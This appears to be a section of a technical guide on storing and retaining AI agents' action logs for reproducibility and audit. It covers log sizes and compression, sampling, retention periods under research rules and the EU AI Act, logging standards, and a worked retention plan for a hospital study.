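In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact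 timelines of discovery.

Much of an action log consists of methods and timelines. Publishing even a redacted log could help an attacker, since a list of failed approaches and the time spent on each would narrow the search. The companies have good reason to withhold the log while vulnerable systems are still in use. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and other organisations may take longer.

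Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, interprets the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. That may well be right, but the evidence comes from the companies that made the discoveries, and outside scientists cannot examine the weaknesses themselves.

Secrecy also gives limited protection. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If another laboratory finds the same weaknesses, withholding the log will only have allowed more time for the migration.

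Some checking is possible without publication. A government reviewer with the right clearance could repeat the work from the full log. For a practical attack, an outside cryptographer could create a test key and ask the company to break it, which would demonstrate the attack without revealing how it works. This test would be less useful for a weakness that is still theoretical or impractical to exploit.

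The companies could also give an outside party a salted hash of the complete log now and release the log once the danger has passed. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the log since. A hash deposited on the day of a discovery might reveal the timeline the companies want to protect, so they would do better to deposit one every day, whether or not their models had found anything.

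## Storage, retention and legal duties to keep logs

A laboratory that plans to release a restricted log in five years has to store it until then. The storage space needed depends mostly on what the software saves, and can vary several hundredfold for the same run.

### How large a log becomes

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 model calls, each of which adds 500 tokens to the context at about 4 bytes per token. Each call then adds 2,000 bytes of new text. A harness that saves only the new text needs 2 MB for the whole run. If it saves the full prompt every time, the first call takes 2,000 bytes, the second 4,000 and the last 2 million. For n calls that each add b bytes, the total is

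b × n(n + 1) / 2,

or about 1 GB in this case. Doubling the length of the run doubles the size of the first log but roughly quadruples the second.

Some research runs are longer than this. In the tests of paper-writing agents by Lee and colleagues, the median number of recorded steps per submission ranged from 261 for one agent to 4,409 for another. If each of the 4,409 steps were a model call like those above, the context would reach the agents' limit of 1 million tokens after 2,000 calls. Storing the full prompts would take up to 14 GB, and storing only the new text about 9 MB. But step counts are only a rough guide to log size, because each harness counts steps differently. The agent with the fewest steps ran the longest, for a median of 19.5 hours.

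Images and instrument data usually take up far more space than text:

| Content of the log | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 1,000 calls, as above | 2 MB |
| New text, plus a full prompt every 100 calls | The same calls | 13 MB |
| Full prompt at every call | The same calls | 1 GB |
| Screenshots | 1,000 at 0.5 MB each | 500 MB |
| Uncompressed camera images | 1,000 of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, 2 bytes per pixel | 8.4 GB |

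Operating-system records can add gigabytes per computer per day.

The hospital run is tiny by comparison. Its 300 model calls would produce 0.6 MB of new text, and discharges.csv would add perhaps 2 or 3 MB. The hospital could keep thousands of such runs on a memory stick, so its decisions about what to delete depend on privacy and the law rather than storage costs. An X-ray laboratory has to consider storage instead, because its images contain no personal data but can fill its disks.

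### Ways to store less

Some methods of saving space lose nothing, while others discard evidence that a scientist or an auditor may need:

| Method | Effect on reproducibility | Effect on a safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Storing only differences | None, if the software can rebuild each prompt | None, on the same condition |
| Removing duplicates | None | None, if the log still records each access |
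| Lossless compression | None | None |
| Lossy compression of images | May change measurements | Usually small |
| Keeping only hashes of large files | Severe if nobody else keeps the files | Enough to compare versions, but not to inspect them |
| Sampling runs or events | Severe | Severe |
| Pruning the provenance graph | Small for a rerun, but hides abandoned attempts | Severe if it removes refusals or unused files |

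Storing differences works as long as the log also records every change to the earlier context. When an agent fills its context window and the harness replaces old messages with a summary, the log must record the summary and where it was inserted. Otherwise, the rebuilt prompts would contain text that the model no longer had. One damaged entry could also corrupt every later prompt in the log. Saving a full prompt every 100 calls limits the damage and adds only 11 MB in the example.

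The software stores each file once under its hash, and each event points to that copy. The hospital's five fits all used discharges.csv, so they would share one copy. Sharing copies makes deletion harder, because the hospital would first need to check whether other runs still depend on the file.

Ordinary compression often shrinks text several times over, but it can miss text repeated from one prompt to the next. The common program gzip looks for repetition only within the previous 32 KB, so it would miss most of what two consecutive 2 MB prompts have in common. Zstandard, a newer program, can search much further back. A laboratory that uses a hash chain should hash events before compressing them, so that it can switch compression programs later without breaking the chain.

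Sampling works well for monitoring routine performance. Suppose an organisation keeps the logs of a random 1% of a million runs, and 5% of all the runs fail. The failure rate estimated from the 10,000 saved logs would usually be within about 0.4 percentage points of the true rate. But if 100 of the million runs involved serious misconduct, the sample would include one of them on average and have a 37% chance of including none. The log of the run behind a particular paper would have a 99% chance of being lost.

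A better method, tail sampling, waits until runs have finished and keeps the ones with errors, refusals or other warning signs. This helps an auditor more than a scientist. The hospital's fourth specification ran without an error, and nobody could have known that day that a paper would be based on it. A research laboratory should therefore keep every run at least until it has decided what to publish.

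Pruning a provenance graph can inadvertently delete evidence of selective reporting. In the hospital study, a program that kept only what led to the final result would delete specifications 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Small files, such as a timestamped research plan of a few kilobytes, are rarely worth deleting. Lee and colleagues relaunched agents that had stopped early, for up to five rounds in the same workspace. One paper's history can therefore span several sessions, and a rule that deletes old sessions one by one might remove the session with the original plan.

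### Retention periods

Rules on research records generally require retention for years, while AI suppliers may delete a customer's data within weeks:

| Rule or terms | What they cover | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US federal grant rules | Records of the award | Generally 3 years after the final financial report |
| Australian guidance on research data | Research data | Generally at least 5 years after publication, or 15 for most clinical trials |
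| German Research Foundation (DFG) code | Data and materials behind published results | Usually 10 years |
| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk AI systems | At least 6 months, once the duty applies |
| OpenAI's standard terms for its programming interface in 2025 | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |

The research rules mostly predate AI agents, so they do not always make clear whether an action log counts as research data. It probably should when it holds the only record of how someone arrived at a published result. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) support this view, though they are not binding and defer to the existing requirements of funders and institutions. They hold researchers accountable for work that AI helped to produce, and a researcher who has deleted the log may find it hard to explain an agent's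 choices.

A laboratory should not treat its supplier's copy as a backup. Some suppliers offer approved customers zero retention, under which they don't store prompts and outputs after processing them, with specified exceptions. This helps confidentiality, but it leaves a customer with no log if the customer's own harness saved nothing.

A customer also can't assume that a supplier will delete data on schedule. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied for several months but did not affect API customers with zero retention. A hospital that needs certainty about deletion has to avoid sending the data or obtain terms under which the supplier never stores it.

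### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the three main provisions:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events should help people to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use.
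- Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control.
- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data-protection law, requires a different period.

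Article 12 lists the fields to record for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A log could satisfy the Act without containing the random seeds or library versions that a scientist needs.

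An organisation also has to keep only the logs it controls. If a supplier runs the model and a hospital runs the harness, each keeps its own logs, and an investigator may have to ask both. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system is placed on the market or put into service, but that documentation does not include the logs. An investigator working five years after an incident might therefore have a description of how the logging worked but no logs to examine.

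None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dates are now:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
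|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, regulated products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Osborne Clarke's copy has no marked changes to the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26(6), so the main effect on logging is the delay. A high-risk system already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents change often, so a dispute may well arise over whether a new model counts as a significant change.

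The amendments also move machinery to a separate regime, so the AI Act's logging articles will not apply directly to an AI safety component in a product such as a commercial laboratory robot. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect several parts of the Act, including Articles 12 and 19, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery law excludes machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories.

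### The exclusions for scientific research

Most research agents would probably fall outside the logging duties even without a special exclusion, because they are not high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Scientific research is not among them. An agent that analyses past hospital discharges to answer a research question does not become high-risk just because the data concerns health.

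The Act also has two research exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on an AI system before it is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Both exclusions are narrower than they may seem. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) considers a university that buys a commercial lung cancer diagnosis system and uses it only for research. It concludes that the first exclusion does not apply, because the developer did not make the system solely for research. A general-purpose commercial agent would presumably fail the same test. A research agent that a hospital built around a commercial model might qualify, even if the model did not.

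It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a system's purpose changes. Meszaros and colleagues describe a system that developers first intended for detecting melanoma in patients but later finished and used only for research. Read literally, the exclusion would not cover this system, which seems odd. EU law also has no single definition of scientific research, and many projects involve both universities and companies that hope to sell the result.

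The hospital could bring its readmission analysis under the Act with few code changes, for example by turning it into a tool that advised staff which patients to phone. The tool would then affect care and could count as a medical device, so the hospital would have to check whether it was high-risk. Running the tool on current patients without giving staff its advice might also fall under the Act. Meszaros and colleagues argue that such a trial may count as real-world testing if it tests the system for its intended medical purpose.

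Stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on the AI Act's research exclusions, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission portal. For now, a laboratory that relies on an exclusion should record why it applies and review that decision if the agent's use changes. It should also keep the log, because being outside the AI Act does not remove duties under a grant, data-protection law or the rules for regulated laboratories.

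### Standards for logging

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, the Act presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others, including those on logging, were still in development.

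ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, is the international standard closest to this subject. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The project page *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body, already gives the international text a 2026 date, while the European version is a final draft. An earlier listing, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, gave the European version a planned publication date of June 2027.

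A second draft, EN 18229-1, is more directly linked to the Act because its developers intend it to become a harmonised standard. According to VDE, a German technical association, it covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what deployers need for monitoring. It distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as a different user or environment. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further guidance.

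Both drafts tie logging to risk management, so they should be more useful to auditors than to scientists. A laboratory could extend their event model with fields for code versions, random seeds, samples and calibrations.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre released a concept paper on how organisations might identify agents and control their access. The paper also covers auditing. This work could help standardise the fields for identity and permissions, but it does not set a retention period. A 2006 NIST guide to managing security logs suggests 3 to 12 months as an example for the most sensitive systems, which is much shorter than most research rules require.

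### A retention plan for the hospital study

If the agent runs on 1 March 2027 and the paper appears on 10 January 2028, a log kept for only six months would be deleted in September 2027, four months before any reader could question the result. The hospital should therefore count most of its retention periods from publication.

Assume that its funder requires ten years, and that its data-protection officer has agreed to keep the patient file for that long with regular reviews. A reasonable plan might be:

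| Part of the record | Keep until | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Final code, software versions, seeds, approved results and decision record | Indefinitely, with the paper | They are small and contain no patient data |
| Full list of events, with scripts for all five specifications, approvals, refusals and hashes | January 2038 | They reveal selective reporting and who authorised each step |
| discharges.csv, in the secure environment | January 2038, with a review every two years | Nobody can rerun the analysis without it |
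| Prompts and tool results that contain patient data | January 2029 | They allow replay and detailed investigation during the first year after publication |
| Operating-system records of file and network access | January 2029, except for selected entries | They help to investigate leaks but also record much unrelated activity |
| Key that links staff pseudonyms to names | January 2038, stored separately | An auditor may need to establish responsibility |
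| Model supplier's copy, if there is one | The shortest period available | The hospital already has its own copy |

The selected operating-system entries cover results.csv from its approval at 10:20 to its export at 10:46. Because the approval event has no file hash, these entries may be the only evidence that nobody changed the file in between. They take up a few kilobytes, and the hospital should keep them for as long as it keeps the approval event.

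From January 2029, the hospital can no longer replay the whole run, and an auditor can no longer check the prompts for a hostile instruction, because the saved prompts are gone. A statistician can still rerun specification 4 until 2038 and see that the agent tried four others. If the harness had saved references to rows in discharges.csv instead of copying the rows into the saved prompts, the hospital could also keep most of the prompts for the full ten years.

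The plan should also cover unpublished runs, because deleting them would hide whether the published runs were selected from a larger set. The hospital should keep the event list for every run on the question until 2038. For unpublished runs, it could count the ten years from the end of the project.

The hospital should suspend deletion of the relevant records whenever there is an investigation, legal claim or serious question about the paper. It needs one named person who can order this, including for backups and copies held by the supplier. When the software deletes a record, it should log what it removed, when, under which rule and on whose authority, so that an auditor in 2035 can tell a scheduled deletion from an attempt to destroy evidence.
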